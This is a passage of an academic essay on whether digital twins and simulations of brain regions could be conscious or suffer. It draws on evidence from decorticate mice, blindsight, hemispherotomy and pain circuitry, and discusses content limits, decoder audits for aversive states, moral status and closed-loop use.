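A recent case comes from *Developmental Xenocortication Using Human-Derived Organoids in Mice*, which Kaganovsky and colleagues published in *Nature* in September 2026. They bred mice that develop only 2% of their cortex, according to Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'*. The mice also lack most of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. In total, they lack about half of their brain tissue, as Lavazza (2026) notes in *When sentience becomes a moving target*.

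To fill this space with human tissue, the researchers gave some of the mice four neural organoids soon after birth. These small clumps of brain tissue, grown from stem cells, filled most of the gap within a few months. The team compared the grafted mice with mice that had the same gap but no graft, and with ordinary mice.

Sergiu Pașca, the senior author, told Live Science that the mice with neither a cortex nor a graft moved so well that nobody could tell by looking that the cortex was missing. In tests, they had subtle problems with fine movement, working memory and social behaviour, but they pulled away from heat and touch much as ordinary mice did. In WYSO's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026), Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute, who was not involved in the study, expressed surprise at how well the animals adapted using the brain they had left.

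Zheng, Turan and colleagues at Caltech have found that a similar mutant can also learn. In *Cognition Without Cortex*, they report rapid learning, generalisation and long-term memory in two kinds of maze. Their manuscript *Life without Cortex* (2024) describes further tests, including escaping from a predator and hunting prey.

These studies show that a mouse that grows up without most of its cortex can still walk, withdraw from heat and do much of what mice ordinarily do. They don't show that the mice are conscious, because walking and withdrawing a paw don't necessarily involve feeling anything. Lavazza argues that similar withdrawal responses don't establish that the experience of pain is unchanged. The studies also don't show that an ordinary mouse makes no use of its cortex, since the rest of the brain in these mice could adapt throughout development. The human brain may also depend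 on its cortex much more than a mouse's brain does.

The mice have the structures below the cortex but little cortex, as the organoid researcher Simon Schäfer points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*. This makes them the opposite of a model of visual cortex. If their behaviour is evidence of experience, it is a reason for care with models of the thalamus and brainstem, but it can't show whether cortex alone would be conscious.

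The results from the mice with human grafts don't settle that either. Their spontaneous behaviour was between that of the other two groups, so the graft apparently had some effect. But Schäfer considers the graft immature and its functional integration with the mouse brain unproven. Even a working graft would be connected to an intact brainstem.

### Blindsight and brainstem damage

A person who loses V1 on one side of the brain typically reports seeing nothing in the opposite half of the visual field. In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues persuaded one such patient, D.B., to guess about things he said he couldn't see. He could point to lights and distinguish the orientations of lines far better than chance. Weiskrantz called this blindsight. *Intact Navigation Skills after Bilateral Loss of Striate Cortex* (de Gelder et al., 2008) describes another patient, T.N., who had lost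 V1 on both sides but walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything.

The eye also sends signals to the midbrain, the top part of the brainstem, and these probably guide some of the patients' behaviour. This is awkward for Merker because his proposed centre of consciousness still receives visual signals, yet the patients deny having visual experience. Merker can reply that losing the cortex also disturbs the midbrain. In the 1960s, James Sprague removed the visual cortex from one side of cats' brains, and the cats stopped responding to objects on the opposite side. Damaging the midbrain on the other side brought some of their responses back, so the undamaged side of the midbrain must have been able to support them all along.

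Blindsight patients may instead have faint experiences that they hesitate to call seeing, as Ian Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). Whatever the explanation, the patients are awake and conscious throughout. Blindsight is therefore evidence that V1 contributes visual experience to a person who already has other experiences, but poor evidence that V1 would have experiences of its own in a dish or a computer.

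Damage to the brainstem can remove consciousness altogether. In *Neuroanatomical Correlates of Brainstem Coma*, Parvizi and Damasio (2003) studied 47 people with brainstem strokes, 9 of whom were in a coma, and found that the critical damage was in the core of the upper brainstem. Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *A Human Brain Network Derived from Coma-Causing Brainstem Lesions*, compared 12 people whose lesions had caused a coma with 24 whose lesions had not. They linked coma to a small area in the upper part of the pons, the middle section of the brainstem.

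A small part of the brainstem seems to be necessary for consciousness in an ordinary human brain, but that alone doesn't make it the place where experience occurs. A beating heart is also necessary, and nobody thinks the heart has experiences. The brainstem might only keep the cortex active enough to be conscious, as most cortical theorists believe. They can also point to patients in a vegetative state, many of whom have a working brainstem but severe damage to the cortex or its connections. These patients open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking, yet most show no sign of awareness. Merker and Solms can respond that the damage often extends to the thalamus and other deep structures, and that an adult brain has less chance to adapt than the brain of a child born without a cortex.

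### A contest between two cortical theories

Experiments on consciousness often come from laboratories that already favour one theory. To reduce this bias, proponents of global workspace theory and IIT, together with researchers who supported neither, agreed on an experiment and specified in advance which results would count as failures for each theory. The neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which is usually called the Cogitate study after the consortium that ran it.

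The team showed 256 people clear images of faces, objects, letters and invented letters, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. It recorded brain activity with fMRI in 120 of them and MEG in 102. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls. The main results, mostly from these electrodes, were:

| Question | Global workspace theory | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of the experience? | Prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects (about 70% accuracy), but did not reliably reveal which way a face was turned | Activity at the back of the cortex revealed both (about 95%) |
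| How long does the activity last? | The prefrontal cortex should respond when an image appears and again when it disappears; none of 655 electrodes showed this in the main analysis | Activity at the back should last as long as the image; 25 of 657 electrodes showed this |
| Which areas become linked? | The prefrontal cortex should link briefly with areas for faces and objects; the planned measure found no such link, but a second measure did | Areas at the back should stay linked for the whole experience; the links were brief |

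The results contradicted some of each theory's predictions. IIT's predictions were better on the location and duration of content, but the missing long-lasting links are a serious problem for a theory that equates consciousness with integration. However, Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where each theory's proponents expect to find consciousness in the brain, not the theory's mathematical or computational core. Proponents of either theory could keep that core and revise their claims about anatomy.

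Some of the results also bear on theories that weren't in the contest. Lamme, like IIT, focuses on the back of the cortex, and many higher-order theorists, like workspace theorists, focus on the front. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues, however, that the prefrontal results challenge only those higher-order theories on which the prefrontal cortex supplies visual content, not those on which it merely makes content from elsewhere conscious.

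The study offers modellers of visual cortex less guidance than its size suggests. It showed that activity at the back of the brain contains detailed information about what a person sees, but a good twin's outputs contain similar information because they match that activity. All the participants also had a working brainstem, thalamus and prefrontal cortex, so the study couldn't test whether visual cortex would be conscious without them. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice, which would at least be closer to the animals that modellers use.

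### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) ask in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* whether a piece of brain could have experiences while completely cut off from the senses, the body and behaviour. They consider organoids, brains kept alive outside the body, and cortex isolated by hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy. Surgeons disconnect a large part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient remains conscious thanks to the other hemisphere, but there is no way to find out by asking whether the isolated one has experiences.

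Cortex that surgeons have disconnected from the rest of the brain is the closest natural counterpart to a model of cortex alone. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) studied ten children who had this surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large area at the back and side in three. The team recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) while the children were awake, before surgery and again 7 to 35 months after it.

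In an EEG, the power P usually falls as the frequency f rises, roughly according to

P(f) ∝ f^s

where the exponent s is negative. A more negative exponent means that slow waves account for more of the activity, as they do in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in the vegetative state. After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. The team then compared the children with 44 healthy ones, both awake and asleep. The connected side of the patients' brains matched wakefulness, while the isolated side matched deep sleep.

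The operation also cut the connected hemisphere off from the other one, but activity in the connected hemisphere did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from below the cortex. This fits the accounts that treat the thalamus or brainstem as necessary for experience. It is also compatible with Lamme's theory, because neurons repeatedly fall silent during slow waves, which interrupts the feedback he considers sufficient. On his theory, isolated cortex may lack experience because it can't sustain that feedback.

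The team concludes that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. Slow waves do not rule out awareness, because people sometimes dream in non-REM sleep, which has slow waves. In three earlier studies, people reported dreams after 12% to 45% of awakenings from it. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, are conscious despite having prominent slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss small patches of wake-like activity. However, the isolated cortex lacked sleep spindles, which are bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus. This pattern resembles the one in sleepers who report no experience.

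The evidence from brain scans is less clear. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, found that activity in the isolated hemispheres of two children resembled that of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after a hemispherotomy to look for the default-mode network, a group of areas that tend to be active together when people daydream or remember. Only eight of the isolated hemispheres were intact enough to analyse. As a group, these still showed the network's usual positive correlations, but its negative correlations with other areas were weaker than normal.

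Bauer and colleagues consider this network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. It can also persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma, so the EEG result seems more informative. Neither kind of recording can rule out an island of awareness, but they make a rich, wakeful one unlikely.

Some philosophers would object that a detached part of a brain is the wrong kind of thing to be conscious. Undark's *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious* (2025), an interview with the philosopher Matthew Owen, discusses the view that the conscious thing is the whole subject, not the brain. On this view, an organoid could never be conscious because it is only a part. But people who have lost an entire hemisphere are still conscious, so a subject can survive the loss of much of the brain. Its defenders would need to explain how much of the brain can be lost, and why a self-contained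 program should count as a part of anything.

A model of isolated cortex can show activity like that of awake cortex, even though the living cortex isolated by hemispherotomy shows sleep-like slow waves. The living tissue falls into slow waves because it lacks the input from lower brain areas that would keep it active, but a modeller decides what input a simulation receives. Builders of cortical simulations typically add artificial background input to replace missing brain areas and keep the neurons firing at realistic rates. The mouse twin was trained on recordings from awake mice, so its predictions resemble awake cortical activity even though it has no brainstem.

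### Choosing a limit

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) proposes a limit for neural organoids based on the brainstem. He would treat an organoid as a "sentience candidate" if it develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates its arousal and gives it cycles of sleep and waking. A sentience candidate may not be sentient, but the possibility is realistic enough that ignoring it would be irresponsible, so researchers and regulators should consider precautions.

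Birch's criterion makes sense on both cortical and subcortical theories. Merker thinks a working brainstem might be enough for experience by itself, while most cortical theorists think it would provide the arousal that living cortex needs. But the criterion identifies organoids that call for precautions, and does not imply that anything without a brainstem is safe.

That caution matters especially for software. A functionalist cares about what the brainstem does, so a limit on brainstem tissue should also cover any component that does the same job, whatever it is called. The mouse twin's modulation module only processes measurements from a real mouse. A module that generated its own cycles of arousal and regulated the rest of the model would be much more like a brainstem.

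No single limit satisfies all the theorists discussed here. Leaving out both a brainstem and a workspace would satisfy most of them and still allow detailed models of visual cortex. Aru, Larkum and Shine might want the modeller to leave out the thalamus as well. Lamme would be the main exception. Satisfying him would mean removing the twin's recurrent stage, which would probably make it a worse model of the cortex, because that stage resembled V1 most closely in Bertram and colleagues' comparison.

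On present evidence, this combination is a reasonable limit for models of a single sensory area. Nobody has shown that sensory cortex can have experiences without the rest of the brain, and the hemispherotomy results count somewhat against it. But those results come from tissue without artificial background input, so they are less reassuring about a detailed simulation that a modeller keeps in a wake-like state. A simple forward-only predictor, such as the compact macaque model, would fall within all the limits in the table below. The table leaves out IIT, which implies that no software on an ordinary computer is conscious.

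| Content limit | Who would accept it as enough | Who would not | What it would permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No brainstem, or anything that does its job | Merker, Panksepp, Solms and Damasio | Lamme, and workspace theorists if the modeller supplies arousal in another way | Models of the cortex of any size, with or without the thalamus |
| No thalamus, or anything that does its job | Aru, Larkum and Shine | Lamme; Merker and Solms, if the model includes a brainstem | Twins and simulations of the cortex alone, but also a model of the brainstem |
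| No recurrent sensory cortex | Lamme, as far as sensory experience is concerned | Merker and Solms, if the model includes a brainstem | Forward-only predictors of sensory cortex, but not the mouse twin or the V1 simulation if their recurrence counts |
| No workspace | Global workspace theorists, and higher-order theorists if the model also doesn't represent its own states | Lamme; Merker and Solms, if the model includes a brainstem | Most models of a single region, including the mouse twin, the V1 simulation and a model of the brainstem |

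## Leaving out the circuits for pain and emotion

Leaving out a brainstem or a workspace is meant to prevent any experience. A modeller who doubts that this works could also try to ensure that any experience the model has isn't bad. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, suggests this for emulated animals in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. He expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so he would assume that emulated animals might be as conscious as real ones. Their builders could then give them "virtual painkillers" or leave out the pain systems. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a similar principle of analogy for how people should treat virtual animals.

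To follow either suggestion, a builder has to know which circuits make pain unpleasant.

### From injury to unpleasantness

Pain normally starts in nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to extreme temperatures, irritating chemicals and tissue damage. As *Targeting pain where it CouNts* describes, those that serve the body below the neck have their cell bodies in clusters beside the spinal cord. They pass signals to neurons in the cord, whose fibres cross to the other side and run up to the brain.

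The signals then take several routes, and *The causal efficacy of consciousness* distinguishes a sensory route from an emotional one. The sensory route runs through the side of the thalamus to the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. It provides information about where the pain is, how strong it is and what it feels like, such as burning or stabbing. The emotional route runs through the parabrachial nucleus, a small group of neurons in the brainstem, to the amygdala (deep in the temporal lobe), the insula (cortex hidden in a fold at the side of the brain) and the anterior cingulate (cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere).

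This division is a simplification. According to *Exploring the hypothetical role of cerebellar pain prediction errors*, the thalamus also receives signals from the parabrachial nucleus. The insula belongs partly to the sensory side. *Modulating Neural Circuits of Pain in Preclinical Models* describes evidence from chronic pain that the rear part of the insula affects sensation without altering emotion.

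Brain damage can separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness. Shriver (2009), in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, describes patients with damage to the anterior cingulate who still feel pain but no longer find it unpleasant. People who take morphine often report something similar. A patient with damage to the somatosensory cortex instead felt something vaguely unpleasant but couldn't describe its location or quality. In pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows damage to the insula, people recognise a stimulus as painful but show little distress and may not pull away.

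The amygdala also seems to matter for pain. *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* discusses H.M., a patient who lost both amygdalae and some neighbouring tissue in an operation for epilepsy. Afterwards he didn't find even the hottest test stimulus painful, which is a greater loss than asymbolia. Because the surgeons removed several structures, we can't tell from his case exactly what the amygdala contributes.

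Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018), in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, isolated that contribution more precisely in mice. They used tiny microscopes to record neurons in the basolateral amygdala, one of the amygdala's main parts, while the mice moved freely. They pricked the mice's paws or applied hot or cold liquid, and about 24% of the active neurons responded to at least one of these painful stimuli. Many of those neurons also responded to other unpleasant things, such as a bitter taste or a loud noise, but about 6% of all recorded neurons responded only to pain.

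To find out what these neurons do, the team genetically tagged the cells that became active during a pinprick, so that a drug could later silence them. With the cells silenced, mice still noticed painful stimuli and pulled their paws away, but they attended to the paw less and made fewer attempts to escape. On a track with painfully hot and cold ends, they visited the ends more often and stayed there longer. Silencing the cells didn't change the mice's anxiety in a maze or reduce their preference for sugar water. So these neurons seem to be necessary for pain to bother a mouse, at least as far as its behaviour can show.

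### Where pleasure arises

Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach review the circuits for pleasure in *Pleasure Systems in the Brain* (2015). Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do. Injecting opioids into certain small areas makes the rats lick more, which Berridge interprets as a sign that they like the taste more. He calls these areas hedonic hotspots. They include parts of the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, which lie below the cortex, and part of the parabrachial nucleus.

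Berridge distinguishes this "liking" from "wanting", the motivation to get something. Rats with almost no dopamine won't seek food, but they still lick their lips when sugar reaches their mouths. Leaving out the dopamine system might therefore remove a simulated animal's motivation but not its capacity for pleasure.

### Which parts a builder would have to omit

Most of these structures also do other things, so leaving them out has side effects:

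| Structure | Role in pain or pleasure | What else a builder would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Detect harmful stimuli | Withdrawal reflexes |
| Parabrachial nucleus | Passes on pain signals and contains a pleasure hotspot | Some control of bodily functions |
| Somatosensory cortex | Location, strength and quality of pain | Touch |
| Anterior cingulate | Unpleasantness of pain | Some attention and detection of errors |
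| Insula | Sensation and unpleasantness | Taste and some sense of the body's state |
| Basolateral amygdala | Unpleasantness of pain | Some learning about rewards |
| Nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum | Pleasure | Much of the motivation to seek rewards |

Somebody who only wants to prevent unpleasantness could keep the somatosensory cortex. Removing only the nociceptors, the simplest option, probably isn't enough. Shriver cites an experiment in which chemically exciting the anterior cingulate made rats avoid a place where nothing painful had happened to them. Corder and colleagues found that after a nerve injury, a light touch activated many more of the amygdala's pain neurons than before, so a circuit for unpleasantness can respond to inputs that are normally harmless.

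Removing the whole basolateral amygdala would remove more than the neurons that respond to pain. Corder and colleagues found that neurons responding to sugar were scattered among those responding to pain, and some responded to both. The builder of a biophysical simulation could delete only the pain neurons, but would need data that identify them.

This list may also be incomplete. Children born with almost no cortex sometimes appear distressed, although little of their cingulate or insula can be working. If their distress is real, a model of the brainstem could suffer without either structure, as the subcortical theories predict.

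### Traces of emotion in visual cortex

Modellers train a digital twin of visual cortex on activity that the rest of the brain influences, so the model may not avoid the problem, even though visual cortex includes none of the structures in the table.

Arousal has the clearest effect. In *Modulation of Visual Responses by Behavioral State in Mouse Visual Cortex* (2010), Niell and Stryker found that most neurons in mouse V1 more than doubled their response to a visual stimulus when the animal began to run. Effects like this allow OmniMouse to decode behaviour from neural activity.

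Learning can add information about rewards and threats to activity in the primary visual cortex (V1). In *Reward Timing in the Primary Visual Cortex* (2006), Shuler and Bear trained rats to expect water some time after a flash of light, and many V1 neurons came to signal when the water was due. In *Learning Enhances the Relative Impact of Top-Down Processing in the Visual Cortex* (2015), Makino and Komiyama trained mice to associate a striped pattern with a mild shock. Over several days, V1 activity began to build up towards the time of the shock.

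The mice whose recordings were used to train the digital twin only watched films, so the recordings probably contain little about learned threats. They do contain the effects of arousal, so leaving a region out of the model doesn't remove that region's influence from the data. The twin also takes running speed and pupil size as inputs, but these don't show whether the animal feels good or bad, because a mouse's pupils can widen at the prospect of food as well as danger.

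### An audit for aversive states

A builder could check for these traces with standard tools from machine learning:

1. List every brain region that contributed training data and every input the model receives when it runs. Record what was happening to the animals at the time.
2. Collect recordings of mice watching the same films in unpleasant, pleasant and neutral conditions. Run the films and behavioural measurements through the model, and train a decoder to identify the condition from the activity of each hidden layer.
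3. Remove the information that the decoder uses, either by dropping an input or by changing the hidden activity.
4. Train new decoders on every layer, and measure how much worse the model has become at predicting neurons.

Step 2 must use the same films in every condition so that the decoder can't just learn which film goes with which condition. The pleasant condition is there to separate unpleasantness from arousal. Corder and colleagues used a similar control when they trained a decoder to classify nine kinds of event from amygdala activity. It distinguished painful stimuli from both other unpleasant events and sugar, so it wasn't just detecting arousal.

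For the twin, the audit should start with the raw inputs. After training, the twin's hidden activity h depends only on the inputs X that it has received. If V is the mouse's emotional state, then

I(V; h) ≤ I(V; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, the hidden layers can't contain more information about how the mouse feels than the film and the behavioural measurements do, although they may make it easier to decode. OmniMouse needs more scrutiny because its inputs can include neural activity, and so can contain signals that never show up in running speed or the pupil.

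The simplest way to remove information about arousal from the twin is to remove the modulation module, which makes its predictions only slightly less accurate. If a decoder still succeeds, the builder can change the hidden activity itself. A linear decoder computes

s = w · h + b

and guesses "unpleasant" when s is positive. The list of weights w defines a direction in the space of possible hidden activity. To erase the information along it, one subtracts the part of h that points in that direction:

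h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

For example, if h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), then w · h = 4 and w · w = 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). Since w · h′ = 0, this decoder gives the same score in every condition. A new decoder may find the information in another direction, so the builder has to repeat the procedure until new decoders fail. Ravfogel and colleagues developed this repeated version in *Null It Out* (2020) to remove gender information from the internal representations of language software.

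Erasing information can also make the model less accurate. A dark disc that rapidly expands overhead makes mice freeze or flee, presumably because it resembles an attacking bird. If some films contain such discs, a decoder could identify threatening moments by detecting expansion. Erasing that information might make the twin worse at predicting neurons that respond to expanding patterns, which also occur in ordinary vision.

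### What a decoder can establish

A successful decoder shows that the model contains information about an unpleasant state, but not that the model feels anything. One could train a decoder to detect fear from video recordings of mice, and its success wouldn't show that the recordings feel fear. The twin's modulation module receives much the same kind of evidence as those recordings contain.

Failure to decode an unpleasant state doesn't prove that there isn't one, because the decoder may be too simple. Suppose two hidden units have the values (1, 1) or (−1, −1) in the unpleasant condition and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in the neutral one, with all four pairs equally common. Each unit has the same average in both conditions, and no linear decoder can classify all four pairs correctly. A decoder that multiplies the two values is always right, because the product is 1 in the unpleasant condition and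 −1 in the neutral one. A more flexible decoder would detect this pattern, but it would need more data and could still miss a more complicated one.

Also, the decoder's training labels describe the mouse's condition, not the model's. If a model had bad states of its own, they might not occur when the mouse was frightened, so the decoder could miss them.

Intervening on a model is more informative than decoding from it. Corder and colleagues' best evidence that the neurons they studied make pain unpleasant was that silencing them stopped mice from avoiding painful places. An auditor could similarly look for an internal state that the model acts to end or learns to avoid. The twin has no such state when it runs, because it neither learns nor affects its own input. For functionalists who think unpleasantness consists in this kind of influence on behaviour, this is a better reason to believe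 the twin doesn't suffer than any decoder's failure to detect suffering.

The audit is still worth doing because it can reveal that a supposedly emotion-free model contains signals its builder didn't know about, which is a reason to examine how the model uses them. But passing the audit shouldn't be taken as proof that the model has no valence.

### Whether consciousness without valence matters

Even a model that certainly felt no pleasure or pain might have moral status. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers defends this possibility by imagining "philosophical Vulcans", named after the species in *Star Trek*. They consciously see, think, act and pursue goals such as advancing science, but they never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. He also wouldn't kill five of them to save one ordinary human. His view contradicts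 what he calls affective sentientism, the view that only beings with valenced experience have moral status.

Chalmers supports this intuition with an argument about people whose feelings are real but extremely faint. If they matter as much as everyone else, it is odd that losing the last trace of feeling would make them not matter at all. If they matter much less, then people with muted emotions matter less than people with strong ones, which he also finds monstrous.

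A defender of affective sentientism could reply that the last trace of feeling makes a difference in kind, because having any feelings at all gives a being interests, and beings with interests count equally however strong their feelings are. But it still seems wrong to kill a Vulcan with plans for tomorrow.

Others object that Vulcans would have no real desires, since desiring something involves feeling pleased at the thought of getting it. Chalmers responds that people do many mundane things without any pleasure, and that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking. Berridge's rat experiments partly support this response, but they show only that wanting or liking can change without the other in an animal capable of both, not that an animal could want things without ever having been able to like anything.

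Luke Roelofs accepts that Vulcans matter but not that every conscious being does. Roelofs's view, motivational sentientism, is that a being matters if its consciousness gives it reasons to act. Pleasure and pain do this, but so can a conscious belief that a project is important. Chalmers finds this view much more plausible than affective sentientism, but worries that it still excludes too many beings, such as one that consciously thinks about mathematics but has no motivation.

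Declan Smithies, who defends affective sentientism, objects that if all conscious beings had moral status, too many things would have it. He imagines a blob on the ocean floor whose only experiences are occasional sensations of brightness. It doesn't care about these sensations, and nothing seems to make its life better or worse, so he concludes that it has no moral status. Chalmers is unsure but leans towards giving the blob partial moral status. He says his intuition is much weaker here than it is for Vulcans.

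A conscious model of visual cortex would be more like the blob than like a Vulcan. It might see edges and colours, but it would have no thoughts or projects. Smithies and Roelofs would both deny it moral status, and even Chalmers is hesitant to grant it. So a builder who could reliably exclude valence would remove most of the moral worry about a model of a single sensory area.

Leaving out the circuits for pain and emotion would do much less to ease moral concerns about a larger model that included planning and reasoning. Such a model might resemble a Vulcan, Chalmers's example of a conscious being that feels no pleasure or suffering. Chalmers warns that if people accept affective sentientism, the view that only beings with such feelings matter morally, they may build conscious AI systems without emotions and feel free to treat them as tools. People could do the same with brain models.

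### Livestock that don't mind pain

Philosophers have debated a similar proposal for animals. Shriver suggests replacing the animals on factory farms with genetically engineered ones that lack the unpleasant side of pain. He would prefer people to stop eating factory-farmed meat, but doesn't expect enough of them to stop.

His evidence comes from two kinds of engineered mouse. One lacked two enzymes that help strengthen synapses in the anterior cingulate. These mice responded normally to brief pain but licked their paws much less over the hours after an injection of an irritant. Injecting the cingulate with a drug that compensates for the missing enzymes restored the licking. The other lacked a protein abundant in the cingulate. These mice reacted normally to heat and pressure but didn't learn to avoid a place where they had received the irritant.

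This shows that engineering can reduce some signs of minding pain in mice, but nobody had tested it in farm animals. Shriver acknowledges that the changes may not remove all the unpleasantness. Removing the enzymes, for instance, affected only lasting pain.

Shriver's critics raise different objections. In The Rumpus' *Livestock Without Pain* (2009), the philosopher Peter Singer replies that removing pain wouldn't by itself make intensive farming acceptable, because cruelty isn't its only flaw. Faunalytics' *Pain-Free Animals* objects that the proposal ignores mental anguish. Shriver partly anticipates this by noting that the cingulate is also involved in anxiety and depression, but he admits that the engineered animals might still feel both in full. *Why we shouldn't create pain-free animals* (Derbyshire and Powell, 2009) criticizes the proposal from the other side, arguing that it exaggerates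 how similar animals are to humans. In a survey mentioned by the Oxford Uehiro Centre, vegetarians and members of animal protection groups strongly opposed the idea of pain-free laboratory animals.

The objection about mental anguish also applies to brain models. Removing the pain neurons from a simulated amygdala but leaving the circuits for fear would not rule out suffering. Shriver's worry that people might treat engineered animals more carelessly applies too, and may be more serious for software. A laboratory that believed its model couldn't suffer might run thousands of copies through experiments it would never perform on an animal.

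Shriver assumes that farms will continue to raise animals in bad conditions, so he compares engineered animals with ordinary ones that would suffer more. A brain model, by contrast, doesn't have to be built. If it replaces experiments on animals, a similar argument supports building it with less capacity to suffer. If it doesn't, the alternative is not to build it, and a small remaining risk of suffering is harder to justify.

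### The cost to pain and psychiatric research

Devolder and Eggel (2019), in *No Pain, No Gain?*, extend Shriver's proposal to laboratory animals and argue that it fits the European requirement to minimise suffering in research. Their main concern is that the engineering could make experiments less valid. They point out that untreated pain can also distort results, for example by causing stress or making an animal eat less. In many studies, therefore, an animal that minds pain less might give better data.

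Devolder and Eggel's argument works for a cancer study, in which pain is only a side effect, but not for a study of painkillers, in which researchers measure pain. They therefore recommend their proposal for most, but not all, animal research.

Brain models have the same limitation. A simulation without a working circuit for unpleasantness can't show whether a new drug makes pain less unpleasant. It also couldn't reproduce Corder and colleagues' finding about light touch after nerve injury, because it would lack the neurons whose responses changed. Psychiatric research would lose even more. *Obesity-driven low-grade chronic inflammation as a mechanistic bridge to chronic pain* links lasting changes in the anterior cingulate to anxiety and depression as well as to chronic pain, so a model that leaves out the cingulate leaves out part of what researchers want to treat. (Some proposals for AI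 alignment would also need the motivational circuits.)

Leaving out the circuits for unpleasantness makes models less useful for some of the research in which replacing animals would do the most good, since experiments on pain and distress often have to cause them. Models without these circuits could still help with part of that research. A drug that stops nociceptors from signalling acts before the sensory and emotional routes separate, so researchers could study it in a model of the nociceptors and spinal cord. Morphine would be harder to study this way, because much of its benefit comes from making people mind pain less.

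A builder could also train a digital twin of the amygdala on recordings like those of Corder and colleagues. The twin would predict which neurons respond to a pinprick without simulating their circuit, so it would probably be less worrying than a biophysical simulation. It could help researchers decide which cells to study but, like other twins, it couldn't replace drug tests.

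## Running the model with or without a loop through a body

Besides leaving out brain parts, a modeller can limit how people run the model. In open-loop use, the model receives input that its output cannot change, such as a film. In closed-loop use, its output alters its next input, for example by moving a simulated body so that it faces a different scene. Several theories connect experience with acting on the world, so open-loop use might lower the moral risk.

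### Three meanings of "loop"

People also use "loop" for two other things that happen inside a model. One is recurrence, in which activity in later stages feeds back into earlier ones, or activity at one time step feeds into the next. For example, a network might pass signals back and forth between its layers until they settle on an interpretation of a picture, then reset before the next picture.

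The other is state that persists between inputs, so that one input still affects how the model handles the next. Models of short-term memory depend on this. UCSB's *Digital Twins of the Brain* describes work by Kurtkaya and colleagues, who used recurrent networks as twins of memory circuits. They found that a network can hold information either through activity that changes extremely slowly or through activity that repeats in a cycle.

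Closed-loop use adds an equation to Sandberg and Bostrom's description of a system with state x, inputs I and outputs O. The next input now depends on the last output and on the state s of the body and its surroundings:

I(t+1) = e(O(t), s(t))

In open-loop use, the modeller fixes the whole sequence of inputs in advance. A system can have any one of these loops without the others:

| System | Recurrence | State persists between inputs | Output changes next input |
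|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat | No | No | Yes |
| OmniMouse in its published tests | No | No | No |
| Mouse twin shown a film | Yes | Only if the user keeps its memory from one film to the next | No |
| Allen V1 simulation shown a film | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spiking model of a fly in a simulated body | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The mouse twin's memory units make it recurrent, but its predictions don't affect the film or the behavioral data it receives. Those data are the eye position, pupil size and running speed recorded from a real mouse. If the mouse looked left during the recording, the twin's view shifts left, whatever the twin predicts.

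A model can run in a closed loop without a body. OmniMouse would do so if a user fed its forecasts back in as past activity.

### Closing the loop for the mouse twin

To put the twin in a simulated body, a builder would first need a motor model, which turns neural activity into movement. OmniMouse decodes running speed from recorded activity, but decoding it from the twin's predicted activity and using the result as a motor command would confuse cause and effect. Much of the information about running is in visual cortex because running changes the responses there, not because those neurons make the mouse run.

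The shortcut could also make small errors grow. Suppose the response r depends on the stimulus s and the current running speed v, and the motor model sets the next speed equal to r:

r = s + gv

v(next) = s + gv

If g is below 1, the speed settles at s/(1 − g). If s is 1 and the true value of g is 0.5, the correct speed is 2. A twin that estimates g as 0.6 overpredicts the response at that speed by 10%, but when its predictions control the speed, the speed settles at 2.5, or 25% too fast. If g were 1 or more, the simulated mouse would accelerate without limit. Errors can't build up this way in open-loop use, because the recording supplies the correct speed at every step.

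The builder would then need a physics simulation of the mouse's limbs, weight and contact with the ground for the motor commands to act on. Head movements would have to be simulated too, since the original mice couldn't turn their heads.

The eye is easier because the twin's perspective module already traces a line from each point of the retina to a flat monitor. In a simulated world, the software would instead trace the line to the nearest surface, as 3D graphics programs do. The twin works at 30 frames a second, so each pass through the loop would take at least a thirtieth of a second of simulated time.

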